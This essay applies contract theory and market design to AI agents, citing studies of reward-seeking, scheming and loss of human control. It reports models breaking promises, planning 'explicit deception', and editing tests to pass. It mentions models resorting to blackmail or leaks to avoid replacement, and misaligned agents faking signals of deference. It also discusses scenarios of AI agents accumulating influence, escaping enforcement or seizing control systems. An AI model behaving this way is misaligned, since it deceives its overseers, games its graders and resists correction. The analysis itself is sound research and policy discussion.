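A teacher who gives out answers does so to earn the bonus, but a model that edits a test file may have learned only that editing test files works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tried to distinguish these two cases. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. Ordinary tests cannot detect this, because a reward-seeking model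 and a well-aligned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so neither copy had an example to imitate. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is acting on what it believes the grader prefers.

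They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at successive points in a long reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

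| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that followed the company's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. It understood the norm well enough but gave it little weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for both understanding and weight, and weight is the harder of the two to achieve.

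Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in trivial matters such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law, while their choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. This difference makes it unlikely that the later snapshots had merely become better at absorbing documents. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in its original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2 in its original model.

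These results fit the multitask model only in part. In both, a measured goal crowds out an unmeasured one, which recovers when someone rewards it. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher neglects creative work because time is limited, and an AI model saves no time by choosing single quotation marks. o3's training seems instead to have changed whose preferences counted. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main evaluations.

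### Wages, effort, exit and punishment

Reward-seeking makes a model look like an employee who works for pay, and much of the case for using contract theory depends on how well that comparison holds. A worker can spend a wage, whereas reward in training only adjusts the model's parameters. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can reliably get reward without having any concept of it. In that case, reward is more like a breeder's choice of which dogs to breed than a biscuit given to a dog for good behavior. The wage comparison fits better once a model's beliefs about reward guide its behavior, so it fits the late o3 snapshot better than the early one.

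Wages also cost the employer money. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models a principal who steers a learning agent by adding payments to the agent's reward, and every payment is subtracted from the principal's own reward. A developer doesn't have to fund the rewards it uses to train a model. In the hidden-effort example, the principal offers only $33.30 because it has to pay, but a developer could set the reward for success at 33 million, or the reward for failure at minus 33 million. Limited liability doesn't bind in training, and nobody pays a rent. The developer's loss comes from rewarding the wrong thing, so the incomplete contract is a better model of training than the agency rent.

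The $10 in the example is the cost of effort. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, while AI agents have no inherent dislike of it, and that designers might be able to prevent shirking through the reward. If effort costs the agent nothing, no pay is needed to induce it, and the rent is zero. But the $10 can also stand for whatever the agent gives up by doing what the principal wants. An AI agent that doesn't mind work still gives something up if it has another goal or an easier way to look successful. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also applies when work isn't unpleasant, as long as attention to one task leaves less for others, as it does when an AI agent has a fixed computing budget.

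An agent's outside option is what it gets if it turns the job down, and it sets the least that a principal can offer. A model cannot turn down training or deployment, so it has no minimum acceptable offer and, strictly speaking, no rent above that minimum. In a scenario they call speculative, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider more advanced systems that could resist changes to their reward. This would give the systems bargaining power, and people might have to buy them out, as one party to a contract pays the other to give up favourable terms. An AI agent could then improve its outside option by its own actions, for example by making itself harder to shut down, whereas the simplest contract models treat the outside option as fixed.

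The comparison breaks down most clearly over punishment. A fine changes a driver's incentives but not their preferences, whereas low reward in training changes the model itself. This gives developers a power that no employer has, but they cannot control its effects precisely. Giving low reward whenever a grader catches a lie may produce a model that lies less, or one that lies where the grader doesn't check. Developers usually stop adjusting the parameters after deployment, so they no longer have any reward to withhold. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the o3 snapshots gained nothing by breaking their promises.

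Legal punishments depend on the offender having a lasting identity, a record and something to lose. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents mostly lack these, and that making them answerable in court would mean giving them assets the court could seize. Until then, deployed AI agents have nothing to lose, which is an extreme form of limited liability, and the people and companies behind them pay any damages.

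### An AI agent with several principals

The simplest contract models have one principal, but an AI agent usually serves several. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests may shape an AI agent that appears to work only for its user. Meta would be one, because it hopes to earn fees from Muse's checkouts. Users cannot respond to this influence unless they know about it. Stocker and Lehr also argue that a user who can only write prompts is much less able to resist it than a firm that trains its own model.

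An early experiment set the interests of two such principals against each other. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, told two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to act as a shop's chatbot and serve the customer's best interests. The prompt also said that the chatbot represented Shell Oil, was deeply committed to Shell's profits and was sceptical about climate change. The customer had $50,000 and strongly preferred an electric car. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000. The chatbot had to choose one and explain why, and the prompt stated whether the customer, Shell, both or neither would see the explanation.

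GPT-4 bought the Porsche in 233 of 240 trials, regardless of who would read the explanation. GPT-3.5 bought it about two-thirds of the time when Shell would see the explanation, but in only 2 of 92 usable answers when Shell would not. Phelps and Ranson concluded that language models can respond to changes in who knows what, as economists would expect of an agent, and that the more capable model was more rigid. In a control experiment, the chatbot followed OpenAI's ethical guidelines and the customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film, or failing that a romantic comedy. Both models chose the comedy in every usable answer, and many people would be glad they overrode the customer.

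Phelps and Ranson put both sets of values in the prompt, and Shell's took up far more of it. They meant the paragraph about Shell to stand in for values that a company instils through training, but the experiment tested which of two conflicting instructions these models followed, so it is weak evidence about conflicts that arise in training. Both models are also long out of date. The lasting part of the paper is its argument that one round of training cannot fit millions of users who want different things, so some conflict between a model and its users will remain however well the training goes.

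### AI agents that supervise other AI agents

The principal can also be software. In many current systems, a supervising model divides a task, hands the parts to other AI agents and combines their answers. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that contract theory applies here with little change. Each subordinate sees material that the supervisor doesn't, and it may pass on only part of its reasoning. The supervisor could read everything, but then there would be little point in delegating.

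If the subordinates' goals also differ from the supervisor's, Rauba and colleagues expect scheming, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a misaligned objective. They divide scheming into two standard economic problems. An AI agent that secretly works against its principal now is a case of moral hazard. One that appears aligned until people trust it, then misuses that trust, is a case of adverse selection, in which the principal doesn't know what kind of agent it is dealing with. AI researchers call these covert and deferred subversion, but Rauba and colleagues consider the new names unnecessary.

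They offer no experiment of their own. Their assumptions of conflicting goals and costly monitoring almost guarantee that concealment will sometimes benefit an agent, so the argument depends on whether the goals do conflict. As evidence of conflict, they cite simulations in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Those conflicts were between models and people, but a supervisor and its subordinates may be copies of one model, in which case they might share a goal that their human principal does not.

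Rauba and colleagues also admit that it is unclear what a contract with an AI agent would be. They suggest treating the contract as signed when a model is publicly released, so that a model that hides its aims before release is a case of adverse selection. This doesn't explain how the agent would be paid. According to Hadfield and Koh, informal agreements between people work well largely because people can use money to transfer gains to each other, and AI agents trained on narrow goals have no equivalent.

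Some economic remedies don't involve payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure, which is why an employer might let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours but forbid a clerk on a fixed wage from doing so. By the same logic, a supervisor that cannot judge a subordinate's work should limit which tools and accounts it can use. Closer monitoring also helps, but it takes up the supervisor's time and can discourage the subordinate from finding things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent has less reason to do so if it expects a well-informed principal to overrule it.

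Economists address adverse selection by looking for a signal that good agents can send more easily than bad ones. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, because able people find it easier. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI agent's willingness to ask for human input could work in the same way, since a misaligned system loses more than an aligned one when it is overruled. A misaligned system could fake the signal by asking often about decisions where it already agrees with people and going ahead without asking on the rest. They therefore think a usable test would have to consider what the system asks about as well as how often.

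## The view that well-designed markets and institutions can make AI agents safer

Some writers accept that nobody can be sure what an AI agent's goals are, so they look for safety in the rules under which it trades as well as in its training. They want protections similar to those that let people buy used cars fairly safely from strangers whose character they know nothing about. A public register lists the car's owner, a court can find the seller, and a dealer who sells wrecks loses customers.

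### Markets inside computers

The idea dates from the 1980s, when Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed in *Markets and Computation* that computers be run as "agoric" systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs compete for processor time and storage space, which the operating system usually hands out like a central planner. One common method gives every running program an equal turn on the processor. A program can then get more than its share by starting copies of itself, at the others' expense.

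In an agoric system, programs would bid for processor time and pay rent for storage, using money earned from the programs or people they serve. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), designs the auctions and rents. If nobody wants a program's services, it cannot pay its rent and the system deletes it. A program that starts a thousand copies of itself has to pay for all of them.

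Prices also let each program decide what to do without knowing about the others. Suppose a program gets ten requests an hour for the same result, which costs 3 cents to calculate. It should store the result as long as storage costs less than 30 cents an hour. If other programs need the space more, the price rises above 30 cents and the program gives up the space.

Miller and Drexler saw an advantage over human markets in that a computer can make theft impossible by preventing one program from reading or altering another, whereas the law can only punish a thief. They also observed that activity inside a computer need not cause pollution or affect anyone who has not agreed to it. That was reasonable for programs that sort lists, but it does not hold for an AI agent that sends emails and spends money.

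Five years later, Wellman (1993), in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, built a working market of this kind to plan freight. Two shippers each had to move 10 units of cargo in opposite directions across a small network. Each could use a direct route or a detour, and both detours ran over the same link. The more cargo a link carried, the more each unit cost to move.

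At first the shippers split the cost of the shared link in proportion to their use. An extra unit cost its shipper about 16 but raised the total cost by about 28, so both shippers overused the link. Wellman then gave each link a carrier, which charged what it cost to move the last unit.

| Price of the shared link | Amount charged per unit | Cargo each shipper sent over it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
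| Average cost | 16.3 | 2.86 | 1,143 |
| Cost of the last unit | 22.1 | 2.14 | 1,136 |

The second total is the lowest possible, and the shippers reached it without becoming less selfish. The higher price made them take account of the congestion they caused each other. The carriers made a profit, which Wellman divided between the shippers.

However, the saving was only 0.6%, and Wellman had written every program in the market. He made the carriers take prices as given, whereas a real company that owned the only shared link would probably charge more. The experiment shows that the right price can correct an externality, but not how to get AI agents with different owners to arrive at that price.

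### Designed or spontaneous, sealed or open

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, consider AI agents that belong to many different owners. They classify agent economies first by whether someone designs them or they arise as a side effect of many people adopting AI agents. They also classify them by how open they are to the human economy, on a range from sealed off to open.

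| | Sealed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | AI agents trade play money in a test market | AI agents make real purchases in a supervised market |
| Spontaneous | AI agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is awkward | AI agents buy and sell wherever people do |

Project Deal was designed and slightly open, since Anthropic wrote the rules and real belongings changed hands, but only among 69 colleagues.

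Tomašev and colleagues think we are drifting towards a spontaneous and open agent economy. No single party controls how open it is, because that depends on everyone's choices together. A shop that turns AI agents away loses sales to shops that admit them, without making the economy as a whole any less open. Owners also want their agents connected to the outside world, because an agent that cannot affect anything is useless to them. New technical standards make it easier to connect agents to tools and to each other. Sealing off the agent economy would therefore require many parties to act together, which is hard to arrange.

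The main danger they see in openness is that a crisis among AI agents could spread to people. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", which automated trading probably made worse. According to Hadfield and Koh, the crash wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A similar crash in a sealed market would destroy only play money.

An agent economy can also be partly sealed off from the human one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving AI agents a separate currency, which owners could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. This would slow the spread of a crisis, but any exchange that makes the agent economy useful can also let harm out. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the leakage problem. They doubt that requiring human approval for important actions would solve it, because capable AI agents could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

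The same paper makes the most ambitious version of the argument for markets. It suggests that very general AI abilities may first appear in a network of specialised AI agents that hire one another, and that such a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful system. Regulators cannot read a neural network's goals, but they can record, limit and halt transactions. How much this helps depends on whether the records reveal the harm, and a payment between two AI agents that are cheating their owners may look like any other.

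### Equal budgets and missions

Even if every AI agent is aligned with its user, two users may want the same hotel room. To resolve such conflicts, Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same amount of agent currency, and their AI agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. A fair result must pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no user would prefer what another user ended up with, including any unspent currency.

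Suppose Ann and Ben start with 100 credits each. Ann's AI agent wins the room for 60 credits, and Ben's wins an hour of fast computing for 30. Ann now has the room and 40 credits to spend on other things, and Ben has the computing hour and 70 credits. The result passes the test if each prefers their own combination to the other's.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make the AI agents equally capable. In Project Deal, stronger models got better prices even though everyone had the same budget. A second-price auction should narrow this gap because bidders don't need to outwit each other, but each AI agent still has to know what the room is worth to its user. People without an AI agent would have no say.

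The second proposal is for "mission economies", a term from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. AI agents would earn currency for progress towards a goal that the public has chosen. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with small trials, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or dividing water among the farms of one district. Organisers could change what they pay for while the agents work. The payments would give agents an incentive after deployment, when the rewards of training have usually ended, but only if the agents value the currency or answer to owners who do.

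Critics of missions for human economies object that officials pick winners and that progress on one goal can damage another, as when an environmental mission slows growth in poor countries. A mission economy also shares a problem with paying teachers by test scores, which is that people or agents can improve the measure without serving its purpose. If AI agents earn currency for every litre of water saved, they can earn it by letting crops die. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and call for careful reward design, but that brings back much of the difficulty the market was supposed to relieve.

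### Identity, records and licences

If each user receives an equal budget, an operator who registered a thousand fake users could collect a thousand budgets. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. People already verified could vouch for newcomers, or a device could scan each person's iris.

Reputation also depends on identity. Miller and Drexler noted in 1988 that blacklists fail when new names are easy to get, because a cheat can return under another one. They preferred systems in which customers look for sellers with good records. These systems work as long as nobody can steal someone else's name. A newcomer with no record could win trust by posting a cash bond. Reputation services could keep sellers honest by buying from them while posing as ordinary customers, as restaurant critics do.

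Tomašev and colleagues also propose using cryptography. A marketplace could digitally sign a statement that a selling agent has completed 200 sales, and a buyer's AI agent could check the signature. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace to tell the truth. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a fact without revealing anything else. An AI agent could use one to show that it can pay for a bicycle without revealing its $100 limit.

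A good track record is weaker evidence about an AI agent than about a person, because the owner can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name. A useful register of agents would have to list model changes as well as past deals.

Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames to tax people, and companies today must register before they can sue in court. AI agents have no comparable system. One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for the agent's actions.

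Proponents of this view are less sure how long records should last. Records help keep traders honest because future partners can avoid anyone who cheated. But a permanent blacklist might exclude an AI agent for one accidental breach of contract, and long favourable records can lead customers to concentrate on a few established agents. Theorists have found cases where erasing some records makes the market work better.

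Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences for AI agents, like those for human professions. An agent might need special training before it could work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and it might have to stay on approved platforms where others can monitor it. They leave open whether governments or private firms should issue the licences, and whether some agents are too dangerous to admit.

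Without a trusted safety certificate, the market may favour careless AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents can undercut careful ones when customers cannot tell them apart. A trusted certificate would let careful agents charge more, but certifiers would have to estimate the risk of complex tasks in advance, which is often impossible.

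### Who pays when an AI agent does harm

When harms are small and frequent, the market can charge for them as they happen. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes small taxes on messages between AI agents. At 5 cents a message, writing to two hundred sellers about one bicycle would cost $10 instead of almost nothing. Rare and serious harms are harder to charge for in advance, so the law usually deals with them through liability.

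Suppose an action earns an AI agent 5 but has a 2% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 20, so the action has an expected net loss of 15. The agent would not act if it had to pay for all the harm, but it would if it could lose only 100, because its expected penalty would then be 2.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of acting | Gain after that cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent can lose 100 | 2 | 3 | Goes ahead |
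| Liable owner with at least 1,000 | 20 | −15 | Holds back |
| Liable owner with 200 | 4 | 1 | Goes ahead |
| Bond of 300 | 6 | −1 | Holds back |
| Insurance that charges 20 for this action | 20 | −15 | Holds back |
| Insurance that charges 2 whatever the AI agent does | 0 | 5 | Goes ahead |

Hadfield and Koh discuss making AI agents legal persons, as companies are. This would leave the AI agent in the first row of the table unless the law also required it to hold more than 250. If it held exactly 250, a 2% chance of losing everything would cancel out the gain of 5.

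Making the owner liable works if the owner has enough money and controls the AI agent, and if a court can trace the harm. If courts traced the harm only one time in five, even a rich owner would face an expected penalty of 4 and would allow the action. An owner could also put the AI agent in a small company with assets of 100, which brings back the original problem. Hadfield and Koh add that few legal systems hold people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. A principal is also normally liable only for what an agent does within its authority, and it is hard to say where authority ends when the instruction is to make $1 million. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that transact on a blockchain, describes it as a drawback that liable owners would keep their AI agents under tight control, but that control is the main safety benefit of making owners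 liable.

A bond removes the need to find a solvent owner, because someone else already holds the money. Any bond above 250 would deter this action, though a bond of 300 would leave the victim 700 short. Bonds also tie up money during harmless work, which is hard on small operators. Somebody also has to decide when the AI agent forfeits the bond. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives this job to an independent AI overseer, but an overseer built on the same model as the AI agent may share its blind spots. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, cites a study in which AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

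Insurance has to be compulsory. An AI agent that can lose only 100 saves 2 on average by insuring against this action, so it would not pay the fair price of 20. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to strong evidence of this problem in environmental law, where compulsory insurance can help.

The insurer also needs to know what the AI agent is doing. If one AI agent in ten would take the risky action and the insurer cannot tell which, it has to charge each of them 2. The reckless agent pays that 2 whatever it does, so it still gains 5 by taking the risky action. The insurance compensates victims but doesn't make anyone more careful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the firms best placed to insure AI agents are those that can watch them in real time, because they can both price the risk and step in to reduce it. Users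 would have to let an insurer see much of what their AI agents do for them.

All these calculations assume that whoever chooses the action cares about losing money. An AI agent might not, in which case taking its bond would not change its behaviour directly. The penalty would still affect its owner, who could restrict the agent, replace it or turn it off. For now, liability is mostly a way to make people and companies more careful.

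### Proposals and rules in 2026

Bauer reports that insurance exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents still falls under ordinary business policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. In one survey it cites, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while in another only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. An exclusion at least makes it clear to a company that it bears the risk itself. That should make a solvent company more careful, but it may leave the victims of an insolvent one with nothing. Explicit cover also exists for some agents, such as one that the voice-software company ElevenLabs launched in February.

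The US government wants to rely on liability too. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that senior figures around President Trump argue existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. On 9 October, a White House task force told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to remedy any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences. Whether the developer or the user of an AI agent should pay is still unsettled.

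*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and leave no one liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in the law, especially for the companies that develop the models.

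Members of Congress have proposed two remedies. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. That draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

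In the example above, risking an expected harm of 20 to gain 5 is careless, but under a rule of reasonable care the victim has to prove the carelessness, and probably only the developer could have known that the chance of harm was 2%. Trahan's rule does not require that proof, but it could make a careful developer pay for harm that a reckless user was better placed to prevent.

Britain's data-protection regulator has said that existing law covers AI agents and that their autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the regulator has also opened a six-week call for evidence, which will inform guidance and a statutory code.

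### Whether the rules will come too late

A spontaneous market can grow large before anyone writes rules for it. Within three months of its launch, Meta's Muse was placing most of the AI agents' orders that Forter counted, whereas a statute can easily take years. *Distributional AGI Safety* itself warns that if connecting AI agents becomes nearly free, their economy could grow faster than its safeguards. By then, companies that profit from the existing arrangements would have a reason to resist new ones.

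Defenders can reply that markets have often acquired their institutions as they grew. Hadfield and Koh note that merchants used private records and exclusive clubs to keep one another honest long before modern regulators existed. Institutions can also adapt quickly after a shock. Within weeks of the 2010 flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. AI agents that spend money mostly have to go through payment companies and marketplaces, which could ask for identification without waiting for a law. In the meantime, Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials, so that regulators can find flaws in the rules before millions of people depend on them.

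This is a good reply for harms that a market can survive. In the 2010 crash, share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, and regulators had time to learn from what happened. If AI agents multiply beyond human control, regulators might not be able to correct their mistakes, and no owner or insurer could pay for the damage. Earlier and stronger enforcement is also risky, because a central system that can freeze any AI agent gives others a reason to seize it. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the AI agents themselves, could take over such a system and turn it off or use it as a weapon.

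## The view that economic models leave out the greatest dangers

Bonds, fines and licences work only while someone can enforce them. Some AI safety researchers think the worst outcomes begin after people lose that ability, and that economic models rule such outcomes out by assumption. The best-known argument about this is between Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano.

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes how people could lose control of AI without a sudden coup. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that are quick to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but Bob cannot learn by trial and error whether he should vote for her. Christiano therefore expects automated companies to raise their profits partly by manipulating customers, and automated police forces to reduce complaints while giving people a false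 sense of security. In the second half of his story, some systems start seeking influence for its own sake. They do well on every test because good results bring more influence, and they stop cooperating once they no longer need to. For example, an automated company might run off with its money.

### Large rents or ordinary ones

Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read this as a claim about agency rents. He thought it plausible that rents and other losses from delegation grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI agents do twice as much for us, we may lose twice as much to them and still be better off. For Christiano to be right, Hanson argued, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the benefits that people ended up far worse off than before, and no economist he knew of had found anything like that. Economists know many conditions that make delegation harder,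 including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and agents who coordinate easily, but intelligence isn't one of them. Most models already assume agents who never make a mistake in reasoning, and the rents in those models are usually modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer ones.

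Christiano answered that the child does worse when the king next door gets cleverer advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer to advisers on matters too complicated to follow, and gradually loses influence to them. Hanson replied that anyone who believes this should produce a model in which both rivals lose because advisers have become more capable.

In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his story needed enormous rents, and he didn't think so. On their reading, AI agents collect ordinary rents, save them, and end up with more influence over the future than people. For example, suppose that people own all the world's wealth and that it grows by 10% a year. AI agents manage it, keep 1% of people's holdings each year, and reinvest what they keep. After 69 years, people own only half of all wealth, though their half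 is about 360 times what they started with. An economist measuring the rent would not be alarmed, because it is only 1% a year.

The serious harm comes later, outside the delegated task. Carlier and Davidson compare it to an employee who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer. A model of whether she worked or shirked leaves out the shooting. Similarly, theories of delegation can estimate how many resources AI agents might accumulate, but not whether the agents would use them to fight people.

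This argument depends on AI agents being able to keep what they gain. Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would become rich through rents, since their owners would take any ordinary earnings. But many AI agents stop running when a task ends, which makes saving difficult. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying slaves who earned rents, because slaves also belonged to someone else. They add that an AI agent's savings might be computing power or influence over people instead of money.

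Competition might also reduce the rents. After the researcher Wei Dai asked why rival agents would not bid them away, Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could" in their claim that AI agents will get rents. They may have conceded too much. In the earlier example of hidden effort, the principal has to pay the agent $33.30 for success to make effort worthwhile. A rival that offers to work for $20 would do better by shirking, so the principal should reject the offer however many rivals there are. This reasoning holds only if the AI agent would rather avoid the effort.

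In the discussion under Carlier and Davidson's post, Hanson objected that they had overstated his position. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different from other agents bear the burden of arguing for it, not that the existing research was strong evidence against Christiano. He also complained that one can accuse any theory in any field of resting on unproven assumptions. Carlier and Davidson replied that they were not rejecting economic theory, and that new models could be useful for estimating the rents of AI agents. They also admitted that it was easy to read Christiano's essay as Hanson had.

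Hanson's burden of argument seems fair for the size of the rents, which economists have studied at length, but it is less persuasive for what a very capable agent does with its savings, a question they have mostly not studied. The disagreement is also partly about values. Hanson has written that people living among far more capable robots should think like retirees choosing a country, and care mostly that the locals respect their property. Christiano also cares about who decides what happens to the world, so he would count the loss of half the world's wealth as a serious harm even if everyone were comfortable.

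### Who enforces the contract

Retirees can live on their savings only if someone stops the locals from taking the money. In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Armstrong points out that real child monarchs have often lacked this protection. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his own protector, Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days.

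These examples show that delegation can end in disaster, but not that clever agents make disaster more likely. One commenter noted that adult rulers also lose their thrones to advisers, so the useful comparison is between how often child and adult rulers do. Hanson likewise replied that a few failures are weak evidence about the average. But the average may be the wrong measure. If cleverer agents make good outcomes better and bad ones worse, the average could improve while catastrophe becomes more likely.

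Armstrong's main point is that economists mostly study employees, managers and contractors in countries with working courts, where an agent who steals too much goes to prison. He argues that Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on institutions or rivals being strong enough to stop AI agents from abusing their power. It might not hold if the police and the courts cannot restrain these agents.

Carlier and Davidson accept that most models assume enforceable contracts, but think the assumption is reasonable while AI agents are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They add that people who could not enforce contracts with AI agents would soon notice and stop using the agents. This last argument works for an AI agent that cheats early and often, but fails for the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story, which would keep every agreement until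 they could break one without penalty.

Another answer is that a contract with an AI agent need not be a legal document. A commenter argued that people will delegate to AI agents by setting the agents' motives, as programmers now delegate to computers by writing software. The contract then needs no outside enforcement, because the agent wants to fulfill it. But training may not produce the motive that the developer intended.

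Hanson also pointed out that plenty of research on delegation doesn't assume enforceable contracts and relies, for example, on each side's hope of future deals. Carlier and Davidson doubt that this hope would restrain an AI agent too powerful for the police to control. Such an agent could copy itself to do the work, or force people to do it, so it would gain little from people's continued willingness to cooperate.

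AI could also make enforcement easier. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce the cost of enforcing contracts and checking identities. This would help against ordinary cheating, but it would help less if the enforcers had the same faults as the AI agents.

### Property, preferences and institutions

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) extends the criticism from contracts to most of the economic assumptions about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Kulveit describes economists as reducing a complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, so whether a model is reliable depends on what the economist leaves out. Economists studying the internet could safely leave out a great deal because it didn't change who owned property or who governed,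 but Kulveit thinks advanced AI might change both.

Most models take property rights as given. Owning something often means that a government or a company has recorded it in a database, and that someone is willing and able to enforce that record. Kulveit points to colonial and totalitarian regimes as evidence that property depends on power. A model in which people still own their shares after AI systems run the economy, the police and the army therefore contains a strong political prediction, though it may look like a technical convenience.

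Economists also tend to assume that people have fairly stable preferences of their own. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with parents, who can usually change what the child wants through explaining consequences, offering new experiences or manipulation. If an AI agent can do this to its principal, satisfying the principal's preferences is no longer a good measure of success, because the easiest way to satisfy them may be to change them. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection.

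The models' third assumption is that institutions work, and the other two depend on it. Governments enforce property rights and limit manipulation, but they might not do either for people who had no economic or military importance. Kulveit illustrates the combined effect with arithmetic. If an analysis leaves out ten considerations, any of which could reverse its conclusion, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 0.6% chance of surviving (0.6 to the power of ten). This is too pessimistic because it treats the ten as independent. For example, if governments keep functioning, property rights probably survive as well.

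Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation will probably make inequality grow indefinitely, until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control the galaxies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that this follows from their premises, but says some of those premises are unstated: that people remain the main owners of capital, that they invest sensibly even though AI systems outthink them, and that everyone respects private property on any scale. He quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal title against a superintelligence to waving a crayoned index card at the sea.

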